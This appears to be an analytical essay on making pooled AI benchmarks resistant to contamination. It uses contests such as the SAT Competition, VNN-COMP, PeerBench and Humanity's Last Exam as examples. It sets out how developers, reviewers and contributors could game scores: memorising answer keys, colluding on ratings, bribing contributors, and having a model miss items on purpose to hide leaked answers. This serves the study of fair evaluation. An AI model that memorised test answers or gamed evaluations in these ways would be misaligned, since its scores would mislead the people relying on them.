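Checking answers is unusually easy in this contest. A solver that reports that a formula is satisfiable has to output values that make it true, and in the main track, one that reports that a formula is unsatisfiable has to output a proof, which a separate program checks. Contributors therefore don't need to supply answers, and planting a wrong one would achieve nothing. In 2020, the organisers disqualified six solvers for outputting values that didn't satisfy the formula and moved four out of the main track for invalid proofs.

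### Why closed programs get only new items

The 100 old instances had been public for years, often with known answers, so a solver could contain a table of those answers. Teams in the main track had to publish their source code, so anyone could check for such a table. Teams that wouldn't or couldn't publish theirs entered the No-Limits track, where the organisers ranked solvers only on instances submitted that year.

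The main-track solvers also competed in the No-Limits track, and the same ones ranked highest in both. Froleyks and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking doesn't depend on the old instances. This is weaker evidence about cheating, because those winners had published their code anyway.

By this reasoning, every language model belongs in the No-Limits track. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can read through billions of numbers to see which answers it has memorised. A pooled test for language models should therefore score them only on new items, or at least report scores on old items separately.

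### Duplicates and a shrinking supply

By 2023, the organisers were also searching for duplicates. Two formulas that look different can be the same problem with the variables renamed and the parts reordered. *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 contributors submitted 636 different instances. The organisers removed 39 that MiniSat solved within a minute and another 70 that were duplicates. Together, the two filters cut one contributor's set from 32 instances to 5 and another's from 20 to 4.

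Some of the 70 may not have been duplicates, because the search relied on simple counts of how the variables occur, and different problems can have the same counts. *Efficient Identification of Isomorphic SAT Instances* (Iser and Gehm, 2026) presents a finer method that also takes into account which variables occur together. Among the 400 main-track instances of 2022, the old method found 25 surplus copies and the new one found only 4.

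As long as enough instances remain, wrongly rejecting a few as duplicates seems better than missing real duplicates, which can spoil a whole test. The competition's 2016 Agile track listed 5,000 instances, of which only 1,580 were distinct. If the copies were spread evenly, the track measured a solver's success rate about as precisely as a test of 1,580 instances, with a margin of error nearly 1.8 times that of a test with 5,000 distinct instances.

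The finer method typically takes about a second per instance. That speed helps organisers, but a closed solver could also use it to recognise old instances even after organisers had renamed the variables. This is another reason to score closed programs only on new instances.

Items in ordinary language are harder to compare, because no exact definition settles when two questions are the same. Filters based on word overlap miss nearly all paraphrases. A contributor to a pooled mathematics test could probably get the same problem accepted several times by changing the names and numbers.

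*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) announced two new rules for contributors. They must not submit duplicates, and they must say exactly where an instance came from if it isn't their own. The organisers would supply a program to check for duplicates. The competition was already running short of new instances, as the results in that paper and in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) show.

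| Year | New that year | Submitted earlier but never used | Used before | Limit per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| 2023 | 306 | 0 | 94 | 20 |
| 2024 | 195 | 105 | 100 | 20 |
| 2025 | 184 | 116 | 100 | 20 |

With a limit of 20 per contributor, ten people could have supplied all 184 instances added in 2025. The figures don't show whether fewer people contributed or the filters became stricter.

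The SAT Competition kept the rule in 2026. Each main-track team again had to submit 20 unseen instances, with the same limits on difficulty for ten of them, and all entrants had to provide source code. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* no longer lists a No-Limits track. It does list separate prizes for solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned, and these solvers have to follow the same rules as the rest. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, contributors also had to describe the source of their instances in one or two pages. SAT Competition (2026) records that the organisers published the selection script on 17 March, a month before the deadline for instances, along with the previous year's submissions to try it on. The contest took place in Lisbon in July, and SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the main-track winner solved 276 instances.

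Making contributions compulsory seems to matter. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) invites people to submit instances, and no submitter may supply more than 5% of a track's final selection. It lists 11 solvers but received only three sets of instances, all translated from existing public collections. Many of the files had the same names as files already in the competition's archive. The organisers could not quickly tell whether these were real duplicates, so they kept the old versions. They also had no time to screen the new instances for difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because this field is smaller than SAT solving, but it suggests that a voluntary call brings in few items and little that is new.

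### How PeerBench works

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for language models. On its platform, PeerBench, contributors write private sets of questions, each with a program that scores the answers. Reviewers rate these test sets, and developers register models for the platform to query. A central server assigns the reviewers, stores the records and publishes the rankings. Contributors and reviewers pay a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

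A test set goes through the following stages.

1. The contributor sends the server a commitment to the questions and the scoring program.
2. Every registered model answers the questions once. The contributor scores the answers and keeps the logs.
3. The server picks at least three reviewers at random. They see a small random part of the test set, as images that they can't copy, and rerun the scoring to check it against the logs. Each gives a rating of −1, 0, 1 or 2.
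4. The platform averages the ratings, counting reviewers with a better reputation more heavily, and works out how much the test set should count.
5. The test set joins the pool and another one retires. Test sets with a weight of zero go first, then the oldest. The platform publishes the retired questions with all the answers, scores and reviews.

The weight of a test set depends on its average rating *q* and its contributor's reputation *ρ*:

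w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}.

Suppose three reviewers with reputations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 rate a test set 2, 1 and 1. The average rating, weighted by reputation, is (0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 2.0 = 1.45. If the contributor's reputation is 120, the test set's weight is 0.7 × 1.45 + 0.3 × 1.2, or about 1.38. The highest possible weight is 2. A model's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on all the test sets.

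In PeerBench, a contributor's reputation is the sum of all the ratings their test sets have received, plus bonuses for things like a university email address, so it rewards quantity. Someone who has submitted 200 test sets with an average rating of 1 has a reputation of at least 200, which adds 0.6 to the weight of anything they submit. Their next test set would have a positive weight even if reviewers rated it −0.8. Each submission also pushes another test set out of the pool. PeerBench relies on fines for low-quality spam to restrain prolific contributors, but a quota like the SAT Competition's would be simpler and would also limit contributors whose work is good.

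### When reviewers agree

A reviewer's reputation on PeerBench is the correlation between their ratings and the final average ratings of the same test sets. This assumes that reviewers who agree with the consensus are good at judging quality. Wohnig and colleagues present it as a proposal and call for more work on how people might game it.

One problem is that the average includes the reviewer's own rating. Suppose each test set has three reviewers with equal weight, and all of them rate at random. Each reviewer's ratings still have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the average, because they make up a third of it. If two reviewers always give the correct rating and the third rates at random with the same spread, the correct reviewers score about 0.89 and the random one about 0.45. The ranking is right, but the random reviewer still looks moderately competent. Leaving each reviewer's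 own rating out of the average would bring the random reviewer's score down to about zero.

Reviewers can also see the ratings others have already given the same test set. A lazy reviewer can wait for two ratings and copy them, which earns the reviewer an excellent reputation and makes the consensus look stronger than it is. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to their ratings before they see anyone else's, much as Pardasani and Singh do with AI judges.

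Collusion is worse, because it turns the reputation system against honest reviewers. If two of the three reviewers agree beforehand on ratings unrelated to quality, the same calculation gives the colluders 0.89 and the honest reviewer 0.45. PeerBench also confiscates deposits from reviewers who systematically deviate from the consensus, so it could penalize the honest reviewer.

Colluders could use this to help developer A. Suppose all reviewers have the same reputation and every contributor has a reputation of 100. A friend of A submits a poor test set that happens to suit A's model. An honest panel would rate it 0, giving it a weight of 0.3. If two of the three reviewers collude and rate it 2, the average rises to 1.33 and the weight to 1.23. The colluders could also give −1 to a good test set on which A's model does badly. If the honest reviewer rates it 1, its weight is 0.07, instead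 of the 1 it would have if all three reviewers rated it 1.

Random assignment makes this harder. If a fifth of reviewers are colluding, they will have a majority on about 10% of three-person panels. With seven reviewers per test set, that falls to about 3%, but reviewing each test set takes more than twice as much work. Full publication also helps, because outsiders can examine a retired test set and its reviews and report anything suspicious. By then, though, A may have been advertising its score for months.

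Reviewers can be honest and agree with each other but still be wrong. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified before its release missed many faulty problems. PeerBench's reviewers would also see only part of each test set while it is in use. If 5 of a test set's 50 questions are faulty and a reviewer sees 5 at random, there is a 58% chance that the reviewer sees none of the faulty ones.

For questions with definite answers, having a second person solve each question independently, as was done for GSM1k, seems better than having reviewers rate it. This takes longer, but a lazy reviewer can't pass the check by guessing what others think of the question.

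### Uneven quality and narrow topics

Compulsory quotas get people to contribute test items but don't ensure that the items are good. In 2020, 11 of the SAT Competition's 27 contributors submitted exactly 20 instances, the number the rules required of a team. For 2023, one entrant made up 20 instances about the production plans of an imaginary electronics company, and all 20 passed the filters and went into the test. Invented instances can still show which solver is faster, but there's no particular reason to think they resemble the problems users need to solve.

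*Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where organisers of many such contests discussed these problems. Panelists said that test sets often reflect the interests of a few contributors, or the kinds of problem that existing tools already handle well. They also warned that different mixes of items produce different rankings. Their suggestions included giving people more credit for contributing items and changing the selection from year to year.

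A quota per contributor doesn't guarantee a balance of topics. Three contributors supplied the 34 cryptography instances in the 2020 test, more than a tenth of the new instances, though none exceeded their quota. A contributor's items also tend to resemble each other. One team's 20 instances for 2023 were all versions of the same question about Bitcoin mining, with different ranges of numbers.

This makes a pooled test less precise than its size suggests. If each contributor supplies *m* items, and a model's results on two items from the same contributor have a correlation of *r*, the variance of its score grows by a factor of

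1 + (m − 1)r.

In the running example, *m* is 20. If *r* is 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the standard deviation of a model's score rises from 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The 500 items then give only about as much precision as 104 independent ones. If 125 contributors supplied four items each, the standard deviation would be 2.8 points. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.2, and comparisons between models are less affected if all of them find the same contributors' items hard. Still, this increase in error is a good reason to prefer many small contributions to a few large ones.

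Wrong answers in the test are a bigger danger when testing language models than when testing logic solvers, because few of the questions come with a proof that a computer can check. Even experts write items with errors, as FrontierMath showed. Pooling can make errors harder to find, because a contributor may be the only person in the pool who knows their subject. Organisers could recruit contributors in pairs from the same field, so that each can solve the other's items.

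### Bribed and compromised contributors

Pooling prevents any single contributor from giving away the whole test, but it also gives a dishonest developer more people to approach. If A pays three of the 25 contributors for their items, its model can learn 60 of the 500 answers and gain 4.8 points. The random draw offers no protection if contributors hand over everything they submitted.

Wohnig and colleagues expect collusion to show up as differences between a model's scores on different contributors' questions. This would catch a developer whose model answered all 20 of a bribed contributor's questions correctly, since an honest model with a true score of 60% would do that only about one time in 27,000. But developer A could have its model answer only 16 of the 20 correctly, and the honest model would do at least that well about 5% of the time. With five models and 25 contributors, about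 six of the 125 scores would look this suspicious even if nobody cheated. A would still gain 2.4 points, which would often be enough to beat equally capable models.

Items can reach a developer even if the contributors are honest, as happened with FrontierMath. A pooled test also needs a host to collect all the items, and a quota doesn't limit what the host can give away. Contributors should therefore be able to read any agreement about access to the items before they submit.

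Deposits deter bribery only if contributors stand to lose more than a developer would offer them. This may be hard to arrange, because companies will spend so much on one good benchmark score that few volunteers could afford a large enough deposit.

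## Should the developers being tested supply the items?

Developers who spend heavily to raise their benchmark scores could also afford to write good test items. Some contests therefore make entrants supply part of the test, as the SAT Competition does, while others keep entrants away from the items. The main worry about letting developers contribute is the own-item advantage, the extra score a model gets on items that it or its developer supplied.

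### The argument for equal contribution

Suppose developers A to E each write 100 of the 500 items. The case for this arrangement has four premises.

1. Developers know where models fail, because they watch them fail every day.
2. Each developer wants its rivals to score badly, so it will write hard items.
3. Nobody holds the whole answer key, since each developer knows only its own fifth.
4. Every developer has the same advantage on its own items, so the advantages cancel.

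Developers surely know a lot about how models fail, but each knows most about its own model's failures and has little reason to put those on the test.

Whether A wants to write hard items depends on how its own model does on them. If every model, including A's, scores 30% on A's items, all five totals drop from 60% to 54% and A gains nothing. But if A's model has learned the answers, A's total rises to 68% while the others still drop to 54%. So the motive to write hard items comes largely from the own-item advantage, which is harmless according to the argument.

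Splitting the answer key among developers is clearly better than letting one of them see most of the test, as happened with OpenAI and FrontierMath. But it is worse than using a test written by outsiders, where developers know none of the answers.

### Do equal advantages cancel?

If each model has memorised its own developer's 100 items, all five score 68% instead of 60%, and their order is as fair as before. As with any leak that reaches every model, real differences between them shrink, here by a fifth. Luck also matters less, because chance affects only the 400 items each model hasn't memorised. The ranking ends up about as reliable as one from an ordinary 400-item test, which is a small loss.

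But developers are rarely in the same position. A newcomer, F, may enter an equally good model without having supplied any items. F's model scores 60%, eight points behind the rest, and has almost no chance of finishing first. The organisers could ask F for items too, but a university group may not have the staff to write 100 good ones.

An honest developer is no better off than F. If B's item writers keep their work away from the team that trains its model, B also scores 60% while the others get 68%. Anyone who sees only the totals will think B has built a worse model. The organisers could reveal the reason for the gap by publishing each model's score on each developer's items. B would score about 60% on every set, while the others would score 100% on their own items and about 60% on the rest.

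A developer can also get the same 68% without any training if its writers test candidate items on its model and submit 100 that it gets right. The SAT Competition's rules encourage some of this selection by asking for instances that a team's own solver can finish. Keeping items from the training team is therefore not enough, and the writers would also have to stop testing them on their own company's model.

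### Leaving out a developer's own items

The obvious fix is to leave out a developer's own items when scoring its model. Each model is then scored on the other 400 items, so developers gain no advantage from knowing the 100 they supplied.

But this gives A a new way to win, by submitting harder items. Suppose every model would score 30% on A's items and 60% on the rest. A's model is tested only on items from B to E, so it scores 60%. B's model gets 30 of A's 100 items right and 180 of the 300 from C, D and E, for a total of 210 out of 400, or 52.5%. The models from C, D and E also score 52.5%. A leads by 7.5 points, although the five models are equally good and nobody has leaked anything.

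Items with wrong answers would work even better. If no model can get any of A's items right, the others' scores fall to 45%. Reviewers may catch wrong answers, but they have no obvious reason to reject items that are merely very hard.

The other developers would soon do the same. If all five write items at the 30% level, everyone scores 30% and nobody has an advantage. But if B goes back to writing ordinary items, its model still scores 30% while the others rise to 37.5%. Every developer therefore has a reason to make its items as hard as the reviewers will allow, whether or not those items measure anything useful.

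### Comparing two models on items from neither

A better rule is to compare two models only on items that neither of their developers supplied. A and B both score 60% on the 300 items from C, D and E. B and C both average 50% on the items from A, D and E, because they get 30% on A's hard items and 60% on the rest. Every pair ties, as it should. A's items can still affect how B compares with C, but they never affect a comparison involving A.

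College quizbowl, an American team quiz game, used much the same rule decades ago. Jackson explains in *Why Packet Submission?* that each team wrote a set of questions, called a packet, and sat out the round in which it was read. With 11 teams and 11 packets, every team could play every other team on questions that neither had written. Packets varied wildly in difficulty, but both teams in a match faced the same one.

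The rule makes comparisons somewhat less precise. If luck affects two equally good models independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.1 points on 500 items and 4.0 points on 300. The five developers would have to write about 833 items in total to regain the lost precision. With 25 contributors supplying 20 items each, any two developers' models could still be compared on 460 items, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

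Comparing models in pairs can also produce circular results. Suppose every model scores 60% on every developer's items, except that A's model scores 70% on C's items, B's on A's, and C's on B's. Then A beats B on C's items, B beats C on A's, and C beats A on B's.

The organisers can avoid this by fitting a simple statistical model. It gives each AI model one ability and each developer's items one level of difficulty, and ignores every AI model's results on its own developer's items. In the example with A's hard items, it rates all five AI models equal. It also rates A, B and C equal when they beat each other in a circle. The standard error of the difference between two AI models is about 3.6 points, which recovers nearly half of the lost precision. The method assumes that hard items lower every AI model's score by the same amount.

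If A's items never affect A's own results, A has no competitive reason to write good ones, or any at all. Fairer scoring removes the motive that the argument for equal contribution relied on, so organisers have to make contributions compulsory or reward them in some other way. ACF, which runs college quizbowl tournaments, does both. It requires packets from experienced teams at most of its tournaments and gives teams that submit early a discount on their entry fees. According to ACF's *Packet Submission Guidelines*, packets have been optional at its Fall tournament since 2020, but teams still get a discount for submitting one.

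ACF exempts teams of new players, and an AI benchmark could do the same for newcomers. If F supplies nothing, the organisers can compare F with A on the 400 items from B to E without putting F at a disadvantage.

### Collusion, related entrants and choice of topic

None of these rules works if developers share their items with each other. Suppose A and B secretly swap theirs. Their models then have the answers to 200 items each, while the models from C, D and E have the answers to only 100.

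| Items used | A's score | C's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| All except the model's own | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Only those from neither A nor C | 73.3% | 60% | 13.3 points |

The fairest rule against individual cheating is the most vulnerable to collusion, because B's leaked items make up a larger share of the remaining items. As with bribed contributors, A could hide the swap by having its model miss a few of B's items. More contributors would shrink A's advantage. With 25 contributors supplying 20 items each, the same swap would put A only 1.7 points ahead of C.

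Developers can also help each other without meaning to. If A and B have both concentrated on coding, each might submit 100 coding items on which their models score 80% and the others 50%. A would then beat C by 10 points on the items from B, D and E if all the models were equal on everything else, and nobody would have broken a rule. Whether the result is fair depends on how much coding the test was meant to contain, so the organisers should set the share of each topic beforehand.

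Jackson reports that some quizbowl teams exploited limits on topics by writing about subjects they were weak in, hoping that the editors would then leave those subjects out of the other packets. An AI developer could do the same. If the test has room for 50 geometry items and A supplies all 50, no comparison involving A's model will include geometry. There should therefore be a limit on how many items each developer can supply within each topic.

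Organisers also have to decide who counts as a separate entrant. If A enters three models, B to E enter one each, and every model counts as an entrant with its own items, A supplies three sevenths of the test. Comparing one of A's models with B's after leaving out the items registered to either still leaves those registered to A's other two models. These make up 40% of the remaining items, so A's model could score 76% against B's 60%. ACF tells schools with several teams to submit separate packets and forbids the teams to discuss them. A company whose models share staff and training data would find it hard to keep their items separate, and an outsider couldn't check that it had. It is simpler to count A as one contributor, however many models it enters. A start-up that builds its entry on A's model should be counted with A, because anything A's model has memorised may carry over.

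### Keeping authors and entrants apart

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, prefer to avoid these problems by separating the roles. In their proposed exam for language models, loosely based on school olympiads, people who write tasks would not enter models in the same round. Alternatively, people could do both under strict firewalls, with conflict-of-interest rules and no access to the sealed test. Different groups would set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report, so that no group controlled the whole process.

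If the ban works, no model has an advantage on the items its own developer supplied, so all 500 items can count for every model. Neither the newcomer nor the honest developer is at a disadvantage.

The firewall is much weaker when developers supply the items, because item writers know their own items even if they never see the finished test. Each company would need to separate its item writers from everyone working on the model. Outsiders would have to take the company's word that it had done so, as they did when OpenAI promised not to train on FrontierMath. The bar on item writers entering models should cover companies as well as individuals. Otherwise, some of a company's staff could write items while their colleagues entered its model.

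The main objection to excluding developers is that many of the people who know most about how models fail work for them. However, writing a good item also takes knowledge of the subject, which outsiders such as First Proof's mathematicians often have. Developers could also publish descriptions of their models' failures for outsiders to work from. Cruz and Aji's ban lasts only one round, so a group could write items one year and enter a model the next.

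The amount of work is a more serious difficulty. If writing and checking a hard item takes two working days, 500 items take 1,000 working days, or between four and five years of one person's time. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that authors would do this work and keep it secret with no guaranteed return, and that they may be hard to recruit for an unproven event. Cruz and Aji suggest publishing a list of authors, making the released tasks citable and giving awards. These incentives may attract academics, but probably won't attract many specialists who could sell similar items to AI companies.

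A compromise is to charge developers a standard fee and pay outsiders to write the test. The contract would give the developers no copy of the items and no say in which ones the organisers choose. Small developers could pay less than the standard fee, since the fee would not affect the scores.

### What the mathematical Olympiad does

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, is less strict than the LLM Olympiad would be, because people who represent the contestants both supply and select the problems. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), every country except the host is expected to submit up to six new problems through its team leader. A committee appointed by the host draws up a secret shortlist, and the team leaders then choose the six exam problems by majority vote.

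The rules are meant to keep contestants from learning what the leaders know. Leaders must tell the other leaders if anyone involved in preparing their team already knows a shortlisted problem. From their arrival until the second exam ends, leaders may not communicate with their contestants, except in an emergency and with the host's help. The shortlist stays secret until after the following year's Olympiad.

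Cruz and Aji say that people who contribute Olympiad problems may not train students. The IMO's rules are less definite. They make leaders responsible for keeping their country's proposals secret, but the ban on contact begins only when the leaders arrive. Until then, the Olympiad has to trust leaders not to pass on problems they have proposed. A leak could matter a great deal, since each problem is worth seven of the 42 points.

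It helps that more than 100 countries take part. If 100 countries each proposed six problems, each proposal would have a 1% chance of being on the exam, so a country would gain little by coaching its team on its own six. Developers A to E, however, would know that all their items would be used. Asking each developer for 1,000 items and drawing 100 wouldn't help much, because a model can memorise 1,000 answers far more easily than a student can.

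However, organisers can separate a model from the item writers more thoroughly than they can separate a student from a team leader. They can require A to hand over a fixed copy of its model before its staff start writing items. The writers can't change that copy afterwards, but they could still pick items that suit it.

### VNN-COMP, where entrants propose and vote

Researchers have long suspected an own-item advantage. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2011) studied planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. They expected planners to do better on the problems their makers had developed them on, even if the bias was subtle. They examined eight assumptions behind common comparisons, partly by running 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems, and found most of the assumptions unsupported. None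 of the eight is about who wrote the problems, so the study doesn't measure an own-item advantage.

VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that check neural networks, provides better evidence. Each item consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The claim might be that no tiny change to a certain photograph will make the network misclassify it. A program must prove the claim or find a counterexample. It gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Related items form a set, and the organisers rescale the points so that the best program on each set gets 100.

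*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs on 30 test sets. Entrants and outsiders proposed the sets, and the entrants voted on them. The 24 sets with votes from at least half of the entrants counted towards the main ranking. The other six had at least one vote each and counted towards a second ranking.

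A vote like this could let a majority remove a set on which a rival does well. Publishing the second ranking limits the harm, and in 2026 the same three programs came first, second and third in both. The entrants seem to have favoured sets that many programs could handle. The results list an average of about nine programs per set in the main ranking and four in the second. The entrants weren't necessarily acting out of self-interest, since four of the six sets in the second ranking were available only in a new file format.

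VNN-COMP also differs from a hidden test in that entrants can study the sets and tune their programs beforehand, which gives proposers' rivals time to catch up. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that from 2022 proposers had to make it possible to generate new random items for the final run, so they couldn't simply store the answers. Any advantage from supplying items should therefore be smaller than on a hidden test, where only the author has seen them.

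Brix and colleagues even encourage the makers of specialised programs to propose test sets that show off those programs' strengths. This makes sense if readers want to know which program suits which job, but it's harder to defend when the organisers add up the scores to name a winner.

### Who did well on their own sets?

The 2026 report names the proposers of most sets, so we can check how their own programs did. The table below gives each program's lead over the average of the other 12, on the sets its team had proposed and on the rest of the main ranking. Missing results count as zero.

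| Program | Sets proposed by its team | Lead on those sets | Lead on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 68 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 3 | 52 | 52 |
| NeuralSAT | 1 | 44 | 26 |
| CORA | 1 | 28 | −4 |
| SuperSimple | 1 | 4 | −22 |
| nnenum | 3 | −14 | −31 |

Vibecheck and nnenum come from the same university group, so the same three sets count as both programs' own. Five of the six programs did better relative to their competitors on their own team's sets than on other sets, so teams seem to gain a substantial advantage when they supply the items.

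Much of it probably has a more innocent explanation. Teams naturally propose problems that their programs can handle, and a program scores zero on sets it can't handle at all. CORA had results on only 13 of the 24 sets. On the 12 that its team hadn't proposed, it scored 21 points above the field, not far below its 28-point margin on its own set. It finished only eighth there, because nearly every program did well.

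The difficulty of the sets matters more for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. The other programs averaged 24 points on the seven sets from α,β-CROWN's team and 50 on the rest, and a strong program has more room to pull ahead when the items are hard. α,β-CROWN shows no own-item advantage over its closest rival, Vibecheck. It averaged 92.0 to Vibecheck's 92.3 on its own team's sets, and 100.0 to 96.0 on the others.

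On one of those seven sets, which covers image-recognition networks, ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT, which finished tenth overall, may have a better method for these networks, but the proposers had removed most of the items with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly reported a proof every time would have been hard to catch. Brix and colleagues had warned about sets of this kind. Leaving out ACT's result raises α,β-CROWN's average on its own sets to 97.5 and Vibecheck's to 97.3, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

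The same seven sets support the claim that developers can write demanding items. In one, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples to catch programs that claim false proofs. These caught NeuralSAT eight times and α,β-CROWN itself once. But the set that defeated the most programs came from outsiders, two researchers at the West University of Timișoara. Only three of the 13 programs solved any of its 45 items on traffic sign recognition.

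A team can also build up a large share of the test over time. In 2021, each team could propose one set, and in 2022 it could propose or endorse two. But old sets often return, and by 2026 the α,β-CROWN team had proposed 7 of the 24 in the main ranking. A yearly quota doesn't prevent this, so the organisers would need to limit each team's share of the whole test.

Even so, the sets that teams proposed themselves made little difference to the 2026 ranking. When each pair of programs is compared only on sets that neither team is named as proposing, α,β-CROWN still beats Vibecheck, by an average of 4.0 points instead of 2.7. Only one of the 78 pairs, SuperSimple and ACT, changes order. SuperSimple finished ninth with 665.3 points, just ahead of ACT with 650.3. Without the set that SuperSimple's author proposed, ACT leads by 650.3 to 636.4, though 100 of ACT's points come from the set on which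 it reported 200 proofs.

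## Tested models as filters and authors of items

A developer's model can shape a test even if nobody at the company writes an item. Organisers often try out candidate items on existing models and keep only those that at least one model gets wrong. This method, called adversarial filtering, produces a hard test with little effort, but it is unfair to the models used for screening.

### What a filter does to the scores

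Suppose the organisers have 100 candidate items and two equally good models, A and B, each of which solves 50. B is equally likely to solve an item whether or not A does. The organisers keep the 50 items that A fails. B solves 25 of these, so it scores 50% and A scores 0%.

Real models learn from similar data and tend to miss the same items, which shrinks the gap. If B also fails 40 of the 50 items that A fails, it scores 20%. If the two models fail exactly the same items, both score 0%, which is fair but useless for comparing them. Filtering therefore lowers scores nearly as much for models that resemble A as for A itself, and least for models that make different mistakes.

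Filtering therefore makes a test harder for every model only to the extent that models share their mistakes. In the first example, the items the organisers kept were no harder for B than the ones they threw away.

A's score will rise if the organisers run the same model again. Language models answer with some randomness, so A will have missed some items by chance. Suppose it always solves 40 of the candidates, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. The organisers keep only the items A missed, which are the 40 it never solves and about ten of the other 20. On the second run, A gets about five of those ten right and scores about 10% on the 50 or so items kept.

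The size of this rebound depends on what counts as a failure. If A's chance of solving an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the candidate items, A will average 50% overall. On a second run, it will score about 33% on the items it missed once, and about 17% on those it missed four times in a row. On items it missed at least once in four tries, it will score about 42%, not far below its true level. A strict filter can put an erratic model ahead of a steady one that is just as good, because the erratic one failed more of its items by chance.

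### Experiments on older models

The best experiments on this are from 2021 and used models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, removed the items that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few items were left to remove. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

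Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few items could change a model's rank, and the rankings differed a lot from one filter to the next.

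When the organisers built their filter on the same base model as a tested model, the tested model nearly always fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which were already too low to fall that far. None rose. Phang's team saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions until they found ones that a particular model got wrong. In two of the three rounds that model was RoBERTa-large, and it scored clearly below chance on the resulting questions. One would expect this if the writers had discarded the questions it got right by luck along with those it could really answer.

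The filters also tended to keep items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and they agreed less on the items that stronger filters left. Some of these items may be difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which might spread the penalty more evenly, but they point out that this wouldn't solve the problem of disagreement among labellers.

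Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to filtering more generally because it can remove every item that tests a skill the filtering model already has, even if the task requires that skill. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates are arithmetic and 50 are geometry. A solves all the arithmetic and none of the geometry. B can't do arithmetic but solves half of the geometry. On the full set, A leads 50% to 25%. After filtering against A, only the geometry is left, and B wins 50% to 0%.

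Bowman and Dahl warn that a model can top a leaderboard of model-filtered items without being better, just by making different errors from the filtering model's. A developer could try to arrange this by avoiding the filtering model's training data.

Their alternative is to check items more carefully and either make them harder or use many more of them. This is sound but expensive, since they estimate that telling a model that scores 98.1% from one that scores 98% takes about a hundred times as many items as telling 81% from 80%. They do see a place for contests that compare how hard it is for people to fool each of several systems, since every system then faces its own adversaries.

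### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark for today's models is Humanity's Last Exam, by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call that drew questions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

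Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 were too hard for the models. After two rounds of expert review, they published 2,500 questions and kept a private set to check for overfitting to the public ones.

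Wohnig and colleagues, who proposed PeerBench, object that this screening penalises the models used for it, which they count as five, and gives any newer model an artificial advantage. They compare it to a test made only of items that one model solves and another fails, which is too harsh because Humanity's Last Exam didn't require any model to solve a question. But the objection is right, and the early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1 are consistent with it. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so blind guessing on those alone could earn up to about 5%.

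Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They filtered questions because leading models already scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement. They chose not to filter again after the final evaluation, so questions that a model got right on a later try stayed in.

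That seems a reasonable trade-off for comparing new models with each other, but it makes the test a poor measure of how much models have improved since 2024. About four in five attempts failed to stump the models of the time, so those models could answer many questions that experts thought worth trying. The published test leaves most of those out and consists mainly of questions the models got wrong.

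Scores have since risen a lot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. None of today's leading models was used in the screening, so the direct penalty no longer affects their ranking. A model may still have inherited some mistakes from a predecessor that was used.

The other problem is wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a good model will usually give a different one, and the question will count as one the model got wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those got through the screen. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. The prizes made this worse by giving contributors a reason to keep trying until the models' answers differed from theirs.

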